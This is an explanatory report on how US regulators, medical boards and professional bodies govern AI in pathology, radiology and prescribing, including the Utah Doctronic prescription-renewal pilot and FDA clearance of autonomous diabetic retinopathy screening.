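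New York was much more cautious, allowing 80 cervical slides a day, or up to 96 with the director's written approval, whether or not the screener used a device. In August 2026 the New York State Department of Health proposed, in *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026), raising the basic limit to 100 and deleting the separate provision for 96. Laboratories would still have to assess screeners more often during their first year with a device.

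### Why tissue diagnosis still needs a signature

For tissue, by contrast, the director can't write a procedure that lets software issue biopsy results by itself, however accurate the software is. CLIA requires a qualified person to make the diagnosis and sign the report. If a computer adds an electronic signature, the person who examined the tissue and made the diagnosis must have authorised it. *Meeting Lab Requirements for Gross Tissue Examinations*, from another accreditor, ACHC, likewise restricts all microscopic examination of tissue to people qualified as technical supervisors.

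Laboratory directors who approve an autoverification rule take responsibility for thousands of future results, based on the rule's overall performance, while pathologists who sign a biopsy report take responsibility for one patient's diagnosis, based on that patient's slides. A bad rule can produce the same error in many patients, but the laboratory can trace everyone affected. The scattered errors of a tired pathologist are harder to find.

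There are good reasons why individual pathologists still sign tissue diagnoses. A laboratory can check a potassium test against a control sample with a known level, but a tumour diagnosis is an interpretation, and experts sometimes disagree about it. A doctor can also repeat a surprising potassium test within hours, whereas a biopsy result may lead a surgeon to remove a breast or a prostate. Cervical smears fall in between, because women have them repeatedly and an abnormal result leads to more tests before any major treatment.

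Some of these reasons may weaken. *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025) reports that the University of Pittsburgh already runs daily controls on an AI tool that measures tissue stains, and uses a standard set of cases to check another that helps diagnose prostate cancer. So laboratories can apply at least some of their usual quality checks to software that reads tissue. The law would still require a signature even if those checks became very good.

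### Slide viewers and diagnostic algorithms

"Digital pathology" covers two kinds of product. One is a scanner and viewer, which turn a glass slide into an image that a pathologist can read on a screen. The other is an algorithm that analyses the image and reports a result. The FDA first authorised a scanner and viewer for primary diagnosis in 2017, but only as a replacement for the microscope, not to analyse the image.

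Since February 2026, New York has required laboratories to show that their digital images include all the tissue visible on the glass slide, and the laboratory director must approve that validation. The state's Department of Health adds in its guidance that any algorithm that helps with the diagnosis may need FDA approval.

The FDA first authorised an AI product for detecting cancer on pathology slides, Paige Prostate, in 2021. It points the pathologist to a suspicious-looking area of a prostate biopsy. The pathologist must still evaluate the whole slide in the usual way, and may not use the software's output as the primary diagnosis. The FDA's device class for such software describes it as assisting the user in reaching a diagnosis. In radiology's terms, this is closer to computer-aided detection (CADe) than to autonomous AI.

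The University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston uses a similar product, from the company Ibex. Albert describes how its pathologists tested the prostate version on 318 of their own slides, 104 of them cancerous. The software rated every cancerous slide as medium or high probability, and gave only two benign slides a high rating. The result is impressive, but 104 cancers is a small sample. A tool that misses 2% of cancers would still catch all 104 about one time in eight.

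The software analyses slides overnight and sorts them by likelihood of cancer. One pathologist estimates that this has halved the time she spends deciding which cases to deal with first. It has not shortened her diagnostic work, because she still looks at every slide.

In a 2026 statement (listed in Discoveries in Health Policy, 2026), the Digital Pathology Association recommends validating the scanner and the algorithm separately. It also recommends that laboratories test an algorithm with each scanner they use, or show that the scanners give equivalent results. The association wants a qualified pathologist to oversee all clinical AI, and it holds that autonomous systems need different evidence from assistive ones.

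### What CAP asks of AI

CAP's concept paper *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology* (Hanna, Olson and colleagues, 2024) said that laboratories had no formal guidelines for checking AI systems. Its 15 recommendations cover the whole process, from assessing risks and choosing test data to managing updates and training users. CAP did not think there was enough evidence for a formal guideline, but by December 2025 Matthew Hanna, who chairs its AI Committee, thought there soon would be. The committee was preparing a practical guide to submit to a journal in 2026.

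For now, Albert tells laboratories that they need to fully validate even FDA-authorised AI. This is stricter than CLIA, which requires a laboratory only to confirm the manufacturer's figures for a test it has not modified. Albert cites no checklist item that requires the extra work, so full validation may be closer to strong advice than to a requirement.

CAP made a broader case in its *Statement to the Clinical Laboratory Improvements Advisory Committee* (2024). The committee (CLIAC) advises the government on laboratory rules. CAP compared AI to a complex laboratory test and said laboratories should verify the software after installing it, monitor it, and verify it again after updates. It also raised a problem that radiologists rarely face. If an algorithm predicts disease from several blood results and the laboratory switches to a cheaper supplier for one of those tests, nobody had decided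 whether the laboratory would need to validate the algorithm again.

In its statement, CAP called for strict delta checks and "a high frequency" of mandatory review before results go out. This doesn't require review of every result, so it seems to leave room for something like autoverification. CAP also wanted regulators to say clearly who is responsible when AI goes wrong, but did not propose an answer.

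Very little of this has reached the checklists. The 2025 edition, released that December, has new requirements for digital slides. Laboratories must link each image securely to the right patient, keep track of scanning failures, and compare diagnoses made from glass and digital slides. Newitt (2026) reports that Karen Roush of the checklists committee gave AI as one reason for the revision. But the changes announced in the College of American Pathologists' *CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront* (2025) include no requirement for AI itself. The edition does have a new copyright disclaimer against using AI to rework the checklists, as a CAP official explained in Path News Network's *Essential checklist updates for laboratory accreditation* (2025).

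The general requirements still apply. In *General Applicability of Existing College of American Pathologists Accreditation Requirements*, Furtado, Ikemura and colleagues found that CAP's existing rules on validation and quality management could guide the use of AI in genetic cancer tests. They said that requirements written specifically for AI were at an early stage. CAP had not announced a 2026 edition by November 2026, but one may be due soon because the last came out in December.

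CAP could enforce detailed criteria for AI in thousands of laboratories but has written hardly any, whereas in radiology the ACR has written such criteria but cannot make anyone follow them.

### AI that a laboratory builds itself

A laboratory-developed test is one that a laboratory designs and uses itself. The FDA had issued a rule to regulate these tests as medical devices. A federal judge threw the rule out on 31 March 2025, a result that the College of American Pathologists had argued for, according to its *News and Updates for Laboratories*.

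The ruling matters for AI because many laboratories write their own software. Furtado and colleagues describe, for example, using AI to classify brain tumours from chemical marks on their DNA. If a laboratory had built such an algorithm into its own test, the rule would have exposed the test to FDA oversight. The main safeguard is now CLIA, which requires the laboratory to establish the test's accuracy and other performance figures itself. The director who approves the evidence may also have helped to build the software. Inspectors can ask for the validation records, but they don't normally repeat the validation study.

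The ruling's effect on stand-alone programs that read slide images is less clear. The FDA regulates such software as a device when a company sells it, and a court might not treat a version that a laboratory built for itself as a laboratory test. Even if it did, a pathologist would still have to make and sign any tissue diagnosis.

CLIA fits software awkwardly too. Its definition of a test system covers instruments, reagents and supplies, but doesn't mention algorithms. In CLIAC (2024), a workgroup of the advisory committee recommended adding them. In 2026, the Association for Diagnostics and Laboratory Medicine (ADLM), a society for laboratory professionals, used *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight* to ask Congress to update CLIA to cover AI explicitly. ADLM opposes creating a second system of oversight that duplicates CLIA.

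ADLM's July 2026 policy brief, *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, goes further by calling for hospitals to use laboratory methods for all clinical AI, including independent validation and regular outside tests of performance. It observes that research groups, IT departments and vendors often run a hospital's AI outside any laboratory quality system, and that it can be unclear who would investigate a failure. As a laboratory society, ADLM has an interest in concluding that laboratories should have a central role, but laboratories do have decades of experience with this kind of checking, which few other hospital departments have.

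ADLM insists on human oversight however capable AI becomes. This mainly means that named people or committees should be accountable for how a system is introduced and monitored, and for what happens when it fails. Laboratory directors are already accountable in this way for autoverified blood results that they don't read.

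## Why medical boards hold the licensed doctor accountable

Medical boards hold an individual responsible, usually the doctor who treated the patient or read the scan. Federal law similarly holds a laboratory's director responsible, even for blood results that nobody has read.

A state medical board checks a doctor's training before granting a licence to practise, investigates complaints, and can order retraining, restrict the doctor's work, or suspend or revoke the licence. In some states, including Utah, the board only advises the agency that makes these decisions.

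A board can't do any of this to software, and a software company doesn't normally hold a medical licence that a board could take away. In its 2024 policy, the FSMB warns boards against trying to regulate things outside their remit.

### The case for a licensed person

If a radiologist signs AI-drafted reports without opening the images, and one of the reports misses a tumour, the medical board can get the records, ask her what she looked at, and have another radiologist judge her answer. Retraining may be enough for a single lapse, but if she never looks at the images, the board can stop her from practising. Knowing this gives her a personal reason to look before she signs. A software company may lose customers or a lawsuit over the same error, but nobody there is likely to lose the right to work in their profession.

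A licence also gives doctors a reason to resist pressure from their employers. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations told the FSMB that professionals in busy settings often face pressure to approve AI output quickly, which turns supervision into "rubber-stamp approval". A doctor whose licence is at stake can refuse to work that way. But if she would lose her job for refusing, the board may punish her for conditions her employer set.

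Disciplining individual doctors also does little to fix faulty software. If an update made a product miss small bleeds in 200 hospitals, boards could investigate the radiologists at all of them and the product would still be faulty. The FSMB wants developers to design tools that boards can audit, but those audits are meant to help boards judge whether a doctor who relied on the tool met the standard of care.

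### What the FSMB expects of doctors

Under the FSMB policy, doctors must justify both following and rejecting an AI's advice. A doctor who follows a recommendation without a reason of her own may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. The FSMB says that failing to apply human judgement to any AI output violates a doctor's professional duties. A doctor also cannot run a tool and ignore the result, because the patient's record has to show how she used it.

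In radiology this could mean a lot of writing. Detection software may mark several harmless spots on one scan, and explaining each dismissal would take time away from reading scans. The ACR is more practical here, since in its parameter it only asks practices to consider whether the report should mention the AI's output. The FSMB was probably thinking mainly of treatment advice, because it says a doctor's reason for disagreeing should generally be that following the AI would not meet the standard of care.

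A doctor may also decline to use AI altogether. The FSMB warns that doctors who underrate AI may miss tools that would help their patients, but it does not require doctors to use them. It also warns that relying on AI too much can lead to misdiagnosis and loss of skill.

The FSMB thinks boards should scrutinise doctors more closely when the tools they use come closer to practising medicine. Software that books appointments would get little attention, while software that suggests a diagnosis would get much more. When AI writes the medical notes, the doctor must check them and will probably have to answer for any harm an error causes. Boards already discipline doctors over poor records, which were the basis for 6% of all disciplinary actions between 2015 and 2019.

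Doctors should tell patients when and how they use AI, explain its limits, and get consent before using it in their care. They must also be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options themselves. Advance consent would be hard to get in the chest case described earlier, where triage software analysed the scan before any doctor saw it. The FSMB leaves the detailed disclosure rules to the boards and asks them not to create unnecessary paperwork.

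The FSMB wants medical training at every level to cover AI and practising doctors to take accredited courses regularly. It also expects hospitals and insurers that choose AI tools to train the doctors, show them performance reports and review the tools. That is fair, because a hospital radiologist may have no say in which product she uses. But boards license people, not hospitals, so a board could discipline her for misusing a tool and do little about a hospital that never trained her.

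### From guidance to law

*Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a note by the law firm Quarles, explains that most state medical and pharmacy practice acts are based on the assumption that a licensed human issues each prescription. Some states have begun legislating to restrict licences to people.

Texas has enacted a law close to the FSMB's position on diagnosis. Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they act within the scope of their licence and review all records created with AI, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI. The duty to review covers records, so a radiologist could arguably meet it by checking the AI's report without studying the scan, although the ordinary standard of care would still apply.

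Illinois passed a stricter law in 2025, but only for psychotherapy. It prohibits AI from making therapeutic decisions independently and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI produces. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies from using terms that imply their AI holds a healthcare licence, and it puts violations under the jurisdiction of the licensing boards. This gives California's boards limited authority over software companies, covering how they present their products but not whether the diagnoses are right.

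No board appears to have publicly disciplined a doctor for relying on diagnostic AI. Until one does, doctors can only guess how much review a board would consider enough.

Australia's national regulator of health professionals, Ahpra, also holds the practitioner responsible. In 2024 guidance, it told practitioners to apply human judgement to any AI output and said that a product's approval by the country's device regulator does not change this responsibility.

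### Utah waives the rules for an AI prescriber

These rules assume that a doctor reviews the AI's output. In Utah, state officials approved a plan to phase out that review without consulting the medical board, and they refused to suspend the plan when the board objected. The dispute concerns prescribing rather than diagnosis, but it tests whether a board can stop AI from taking over a doctor's task.

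Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox, in which the state temporarily waives rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. Under the Utah Code's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2026), the office grants these waivers by signing an agreement with the company and the relevant agencies. It has signed one with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, another law firm note, Utah relaxed its rules on licensure, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing.

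A patient confirms their identity on Doctronic's website, and a chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either renews it or passes the patient to one of the company's doctors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* The AI is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

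Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has three parties: the office, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing, which the medical board advises. The agreement preserves the right of patients, third parties and the rest of state government to seek remedies if the AI harms someone. It makes an exception for the Division, which normally disciplines prescribers but agreed to limit its use of that power. The Division can resume its normal powers if Doctronic breaches its obligations and cannot fix the problem. The office can also end the agreement at any time for any reason, and Doctronic must send it monthly reports.

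The state planned three phases of review:

- In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- In phase two, the AI sends the renewal itself and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards.
- In phase three, doctors check only a random sample.

According to Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, phase one was originally meant to cover the first 250 patients and phase two the next 1,000.

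### The board objects

The board learned of the pilot only after it had started. At its March 2026 meeting, members complained to Zach Boyd, director of the AI office, that the company was renewing prescriptions without seeing patients, as KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, later told the Inquirer that the message to the board had been "you don't have a say in it".

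On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), eight doctors and three physician assistants, signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical decision, because the prescriber may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new drug interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without that review, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The members also objected that nobody had consulted them, and suggested that the state had let "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety.

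The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), Boyd and Mark Steinagel, who heads the licensing division, replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI had to check for side effects, interactions and allergies in every phase. They denied having any financial interest in the outcome.

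Boyd and Steinagel also reminded the members that the board "serves in an advisory capacity". In a footnote, they objected that the state's open-meetings law allows such letters to come only from public meetings. But they offered to share data and to seek the board's views on future proposals.

The reply is fairly convincing about phase one. A doctor who reviews each renewal can catch the problems the board described, if the AI has collected enough information. The reply is less convincing about phases two and three, when a patient could pick up a drug before any doctor had looked at the case. Smith gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

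The board had expertise, and a large majority of its members supported the letter, but it could not veto the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that no pilot can proceed unless the head of the relevant agency signs. For Doctronic, the relevant agency was Steinagel's division. Under a similar law in a state where the medical board is itself the licensing agency, the board might have been able to block the pilot.

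### Where the pilot stands

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that, about three months after launch, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

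Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When that doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. When the AI did not recommend renewal, doctors agreed with it in 69% of cases and thought it too cautious in the rest.

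If the pattern held without prior review, about one renewal in 11 would go out even though the first doctor would have wanted more information. For about three in 100, neither doctor would have been satisfied. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, so the true rates could be better or worse. The office has since started an independent review. The office told the board in its slides, *Healthcare AI*, that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

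In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe and effective. It did not consider agreement between doctors and the software enough, and wanted studies to check whether the AI misses clinically important problems. Agreement rates can hide these problems. If the chatbot never asks about a symptom, a doctor who reads only its notes may approve the same mistake. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor on the AI office's advisory group, was more favourable and described the safeguards as meaningful in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

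The board has gained some influence since April. At one meeting, Smith had to ask whether the board had the authority to propose a working group with the AI office (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The group now exists, and the office presents new proposals to it before approving them. The office asked the board for help with about 40 proposals. Two other companies already have renewal pilots, and another pilot lets an AI treat acne.

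The state has also tightened Doctronic's terms. It removed the sedative butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list. To leave phase one, Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total. The AI office must still approve the move out of phase one.

The pilot was still in phase one around August 2026, and the state does not appear to have announced a move to phase two since. The state told the board that doctors would review phase-one renewals soon after the AI issued them, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in that phase.

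It is also unclear when the agreement expires. According to the office's FAQ, the term runs from October 2025 to October 2026, and any extension would need a new decision. But the board dated the agreement to 6 January 2026, and it runs for 12 months from signing, which would take it into January 2027.

Even in the later phases, every prescription will carry a licensed doctor's name. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the doctor approves each renewal either directly or through a protocol that doctors have set for the AI. Approval by protocol resembles the way a laboratory director takes responsibility for automatically released blood results, but it is hard to reconcile with the FSMB's 2024 policy, which requires a doctor to apply human judgement to any AI output. If a renewal that no doctor had read harmed a patient, a board would have to decide whether writing a good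 protocol counted as judgement.

### The FSMB's new workgroup

On 19 May 2026, a month after the Utah letters, the FSMB announced a workgroup to address such questions. According to *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026), the group will focus on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. It will review the 2024 policy, the evidence on safety, state sandboxes, and AI services sold directly to patients. It will then identify gaps in regulation and draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards on doctors' qualifications and oversight duties, consent, documentation, and the standards of care that should apply to AI tools.

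The last of these, a standard of care for the tool itself, could be an important change because it would come closer to judging the software. In 2024 the FSMB wrote mainly about what doctors should do with AI. The workgroup does not appear to have published any recommendations yet. Any guidelines would still be advice, and Utah has shown that a board's advice can count for little when officials disagree.

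### What the AMA adopted, and what it didn't

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, debated autonomous AI at its annual meeting in June 2026. Delegates considered three draft resolutions and a committee's alternative. They softened the alternative before adopting it, according to the preliminary record, the AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026).

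| Text | What it asked the AMA to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 238 | Seek laws banning AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescribing | Not adopted |
| Resolution 246 | Draft model laws against AI as a substitute for a doctor in prescribing, and against the FSMB enabling licences for AI | Not adopted |
| Resolution 249 | Advocate that an appropriate body license autonomous clinical AI, which would work under direct supervision by doctors | Not adopted |
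| Committee's alternative | Seek the ban in Resolution 238, and study licensing | Ban replaced, study kept |
| Final text | Seek laws that set conditions for autonomous and semi-autonomous AI, and study its licensing | Adopted |

The adopted conditions require AI tools to work within a team led by a doctor and "at the direction of the treating physician", and to have transparent, auditable data showing that they are safe and effective. "At the direction of" need not mean that the doctor checks each result. A doctor who orders an autonomous eye test for a patient with diabetes is arguably directing the AI, even if nobody reviews the images. The final text therefore leaves more room for autonomous diagnosis than the proposed ban did.

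The AMA gave a firmer impression in its press release, which described AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". Under its older policy, which is also fairly strict, a "qualified human" should, with few exceptions, be able to intervene in medical decisions or override the AI. The AMA defines this person as a licensed doctor who could provide the same service without AI, much as the ACR defines a qualified end-user.

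The proposal against licences for AI began as a March draft, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), which cited the Doctronic pilot and a think tank's model bill for autonomous AI providers. It targeted the wrong body, because the FSMB cannot license anyone. States issue medical licences, and a law restricting the FSMB would not stop a legislature from creating a licence for AI. Delegates instead told the AMA to study the idea, including its possible effects on the profession and on doctors' relationships with patients.

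*With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) describes less contentious policies that delegates also adopted. The AMA will press for insurers to disclose the clinical logic and evidence behind AI tools used to deny coverage, and for audits of those tools at least once a year. It will work on standards for how decision-support software cites and evaluates medical evidence. It also strongly recommends training doctors before they use AI in medical records.

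### Pressure on the boards

In their July letter, Public Citizen and its allies asked the FSMB to go further than the AMA by pushing boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until regulators have reviewed their legality and safety. They want a licensed clinician to review each patient's circumstances, and they think technology officials should defer to medical boards on clinical questions.

They also want companies to keep records of what information the AI used, what it recommended and how the clinician responded. Boards would need these records however much autonomy they allowed the AI, because without them an investigator could not tell whether the doctor had ignored a warning or the software had never given one.

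The organisations also asked boards to coordinate with federal regulators, because several legal scholars think autonomous prescribing software is probably a medical device. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

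## How FDA clearance fixes what an AI may do and who may use it

It is debatable whether Doctronic's prescribing software needs the FDA's permission, but software that analyses medical images to help diagnose disease clearly does. A company that wants to sell such software must tell the FDA what the software is for, which patients it suits and who should use it. The FDA's permission covers only that use, which in radiology involves a doctor who interprets the image.

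### How a product reaches the market

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most AI products fall into Class II, for moderate risk, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Their makers usually apply for 510(k) clearance, which the FDA grants if it judges a product "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market.

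Suppose a company has built software that marks possible rib fractures on X-rays. It first writes down the intended use, which is the product's general purpose, and the indications for use, which name the condition and the patients. In this case, the stated use might be helping doctors find rib fractures in adults. The company then looks for a predicate, an older product to compare its own with, such as an existing fracture detector. The two must have the same intended use. Their technology can differ if the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and the company can show that its product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

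The company must also meet the special controls, which are requirements the FDA sets for a whole type of Class II device. For detection software, these include a description of the algorithm and the results of performance tests. The labelling must describe the intended user, the training that user needs, and how to read images with the software. It must also warn of situations where the software may fail. If the FDA accepts all this, it clears the product for sale.

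If a new kind of low- or moderate-risk product has no predicate, the company can make a De Novo request, and the FDA weighs the product's benefits and risks without a comparison device. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type with its own special controls, and other companies can then use the product as their predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, a more demanding route that the cervical screener AutoPap took in the 1990s. News reports often describe all three outcomes as "FDA approval", which can make a cleared product sound more thoroughly tested than it is.

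By September 2026 the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries, 1,230 of them in radiology, according to Mesko in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of all the entries, 1,553 (96%) came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo requests and 21 through premarket approval. The list is probably incomplete, because the FDA finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, as Carey notes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

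### How a doctor becomes part of the product

The FDA's definition of detection software (CADe) leaves the review to a qualified reader. A company that advertised its rib-fracture software as a replacement for that review would therefore be selling a product the FDA had not cleared.

The next company has a strong reason to adopt the same wording. If its fracture detector also assists a doctor, the company can cite the first detector as its predicate. If the detector works without a doctor, the FDA will probably treat that as a new intended use, and the company will need a De Novo request or premarket approval, with evidence that the software is safe when used alone. Most companies choose the easier route, so an assumption the FDA accepted for early products carries over to later ones, even if the later software is much better.

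The intended user doesn't have to be a radiologist. In 2018 the FDA authorised OsteoDetect, which marks wrist fractures on X-rays, for clinicians in settings that included primary care and emergency medicine. These clinicians still had to review the X-rays themselves.

The American College of Radiology (ACR) would like the FDA and manufacturers to be more specific about who may use imaging AI. In comments on draft FDA guidance, it argued that radiologists reduce the risk of imaging AI because they can interpret the images without it. The ACR's definition of a qualified end-user is based on the same reasoning. If the FDA wrote that definition into product labelling, the ACR's voluntary advice would become part of the terms on which companies sell their software. That would make some products safer, but it could stop companies from marketing them to clinics that have no radiologist.

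Most diagnostic AI is also prescription-only, so companies may sell it only to licensed practitioners or on their orders. This rule does not determine who reads the image, so a doctor can order an autonomous test without interpreting the result, much as with a blood test.

### Testing the software and testing its readers

In a stand-alone test, the company runs its software on stored images with known diagnoses, for example from a biopsy or a panel of experts. It then calculates the share of diseased patients the software identifies (its sensitivity) and the share of healthy patients it clears (its specificity).

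In a reader study, several doctors interpret the same images with and without the software, often weeks apart so that they don't remember the cases. The company compares their accuracy in the two conditions. One weakness of this design is that the images usually include far more disease than doctors see in ordinary work. Another is that the doctors know they are in a study, so they may be more careful than usual.

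A good stand-alone score doesn't guarantee a good result in a reader study. Suppose radiologists find 80 of 100 cancers by themselves and the software finds 90. If those 90 include the 20 that the radiologists miss, together they could find all 100. But if the radiologists dismiss the software's correct marks as false alarms, they will still find only 80. They could even find fewer than 80 if they drop correct suspicions because the software marked nothing.

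The FDA wants evidence about how doctors perform with both detection (CADe) and diagnosis (CADx) software. A CADe study tests whether the software helps doctors find more abnormalities, while a CADx study tests whether it helps them more accurately judge an abnormality they have already found, for instance whether a breast lump is cancerous. The FDA drew this distinction when it refused a request from Harrison.ai to exempt some imaging software from 510(k) review. Carey reports that the FDA considers the methods for testing a detection tool different from those for testing a tool that scores a finding the user has picked out.

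The FDA can judge triage software (CADt) mainly on its own accuracy and speed, because a radiologist will read every scan anyway. Such products continue to appear, including a2z-Omni-Triage, which the FDA cleared in November 2026 for CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, a2z Radiology's third for those scans (Imaging Technology News, *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage*, 2026).

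None of this evidence would justify removing the doctor. A reader study measures how well doctors perform with the software, so it doesn't show how well the software performs without them. A stand-alone test of triage software comes closer to justifying it, but it covers only the conditions the software looks for.

### An eye test without a specialist

The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, shows what evidence the agency has accepted for autonomous AI. IDx submitted a De Novo request in January 2018, and the FDA granted it that April. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) calls IDx-DR the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. But AutoPap, which used much older technology, had been clearing some cervical smears without human review since 1998.

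The test checks patients in primary care clinics for diabetic retinopathy that is worse than mild. A staff member photographs each eye twice and sends the pictures to the company's server. If the pictures are too poor to use, the software prompts staff to retake them. Otherwise, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, it reports either that it detected the disease and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it did not and the patient should be tested again in 12 months.

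Abràmoff, who founded the company, and his colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who operated the camera had never photographed eyes and received four hours of training. At the same visit, a certified photographer took more detailed images with a different camera. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographer's images without knowing the software's results, and their grades served as the correct answers.

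The trial produced usable results for 819 people, of whom 198 had the disease. The software identified 173 of these, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 people without the disease, a specificity of 89.5%. The researchers had recruited extra people with high blood sugar, and correcting for this gave a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial. But the margin of error for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. About 27% of positive results were false alarms. The system missed 25 patients, but none of the 16 with proliferative retinopathy, an advanced form that can cause blindness.

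An almost identical version of the software had achieved a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, a rate at which it would miss 3 in every 100 patients with the disease. In the trial, it missed about 13 in every 100. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference to a tougher comparison, less experienced photographers and a more realistic group of patients. The difference is a strong reason to test autonomous software in the clinics where people will use it.

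Specialists miss cases too. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, measured against the same grading scale. Those studies involved other patients, so they don't prove that the software is better.

### Why this task suited autonomy

The FDA limited IDx-DR to people not already diagnosed with retinopathy and to pictures from one model of camera, according to the agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*. The manufacturer had to provide training and warn users not to rely on the software to detect other diseases.

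That warning matters because the software can miss things an eye specialist might notice. In the trial, 11 people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not refer six of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about two of the six had glaucoma. Radiologists raise this problem about single-task software, but here it affected few people, and according to the labelling, patients should have separate glaucoma screening.

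The task also has features that most radiology lacks. It involves a single question, for which eye specialists have an established grading scale. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later test may catch what an earlier one missed, whereas a missed clot in the chest case described earlier could kill the patient within days. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

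Fewer than half of people with diabetes had eye examinations as often as recommended, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, so for many patients the realistic alternative to the software was no test at all. An autonomous test in a clinic they already visit could help them even if it misses some cases.

The FDA expected some patients whose disease the test missed to be correctly diagnosed at their annual eye examination. But the product is most useful to people who skip those examinations, and a negative result might make them feel even less need to go. The advice to repeat the test after a year is a better safeguard, if patients follow it.

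The De Novo decision also made it easier for similar products to be cleared. BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* noted at the time that IDx-DR could serve as the predicate for later products. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared a competing product from AEYE Health through the 510(k) route in 2022, with almost the same indications and for the same camera. A later product can therefore be cleared to work without a doctor's review if its predicate was, just as it can take on a predicate's requirement for that review.

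No radiology product appears to have FDA permission to issue a result without a doctor. The FDA has not banned such products, and a company could submit a De Novo request for one, such as software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own. If the FDA granted it, competitors could use that product as a predicate, so a single decision could change the market considerably. Medicare would still require hospitals to have a practitioner sign the interpretation.

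### Mammography

The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms, even outside hospitals. Congress passed the law after finding that the quality of breast imaging varied widely. Because the requirement is in the Act itself, Congress would have to change the law to remove it, and the FDA could not do so by authorising an autonomous product.

The FDA's regulations under the Act require a "qualified" interpreting physician to have a medical licence, specialist training in mammography, and experience interpreting at least 240 mammograms under supervision. To stay qualified, the physician must normally interpret at least 960 mammograms every two years and continue to take courses. The report must name the physician who interpreted the images. Facilities must follow up positive mammograms, compare them with biopsy results, and review the outcomes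 for each physician.

Software can mark suspicious areas on mammograms or suggest which ones to read first, but a physician has to interpret every mammogram. If AI cleared the obviously normal ones by itself, physicians would have fewer to read, and some might struggle to reach the 960 they need to stay qualified.

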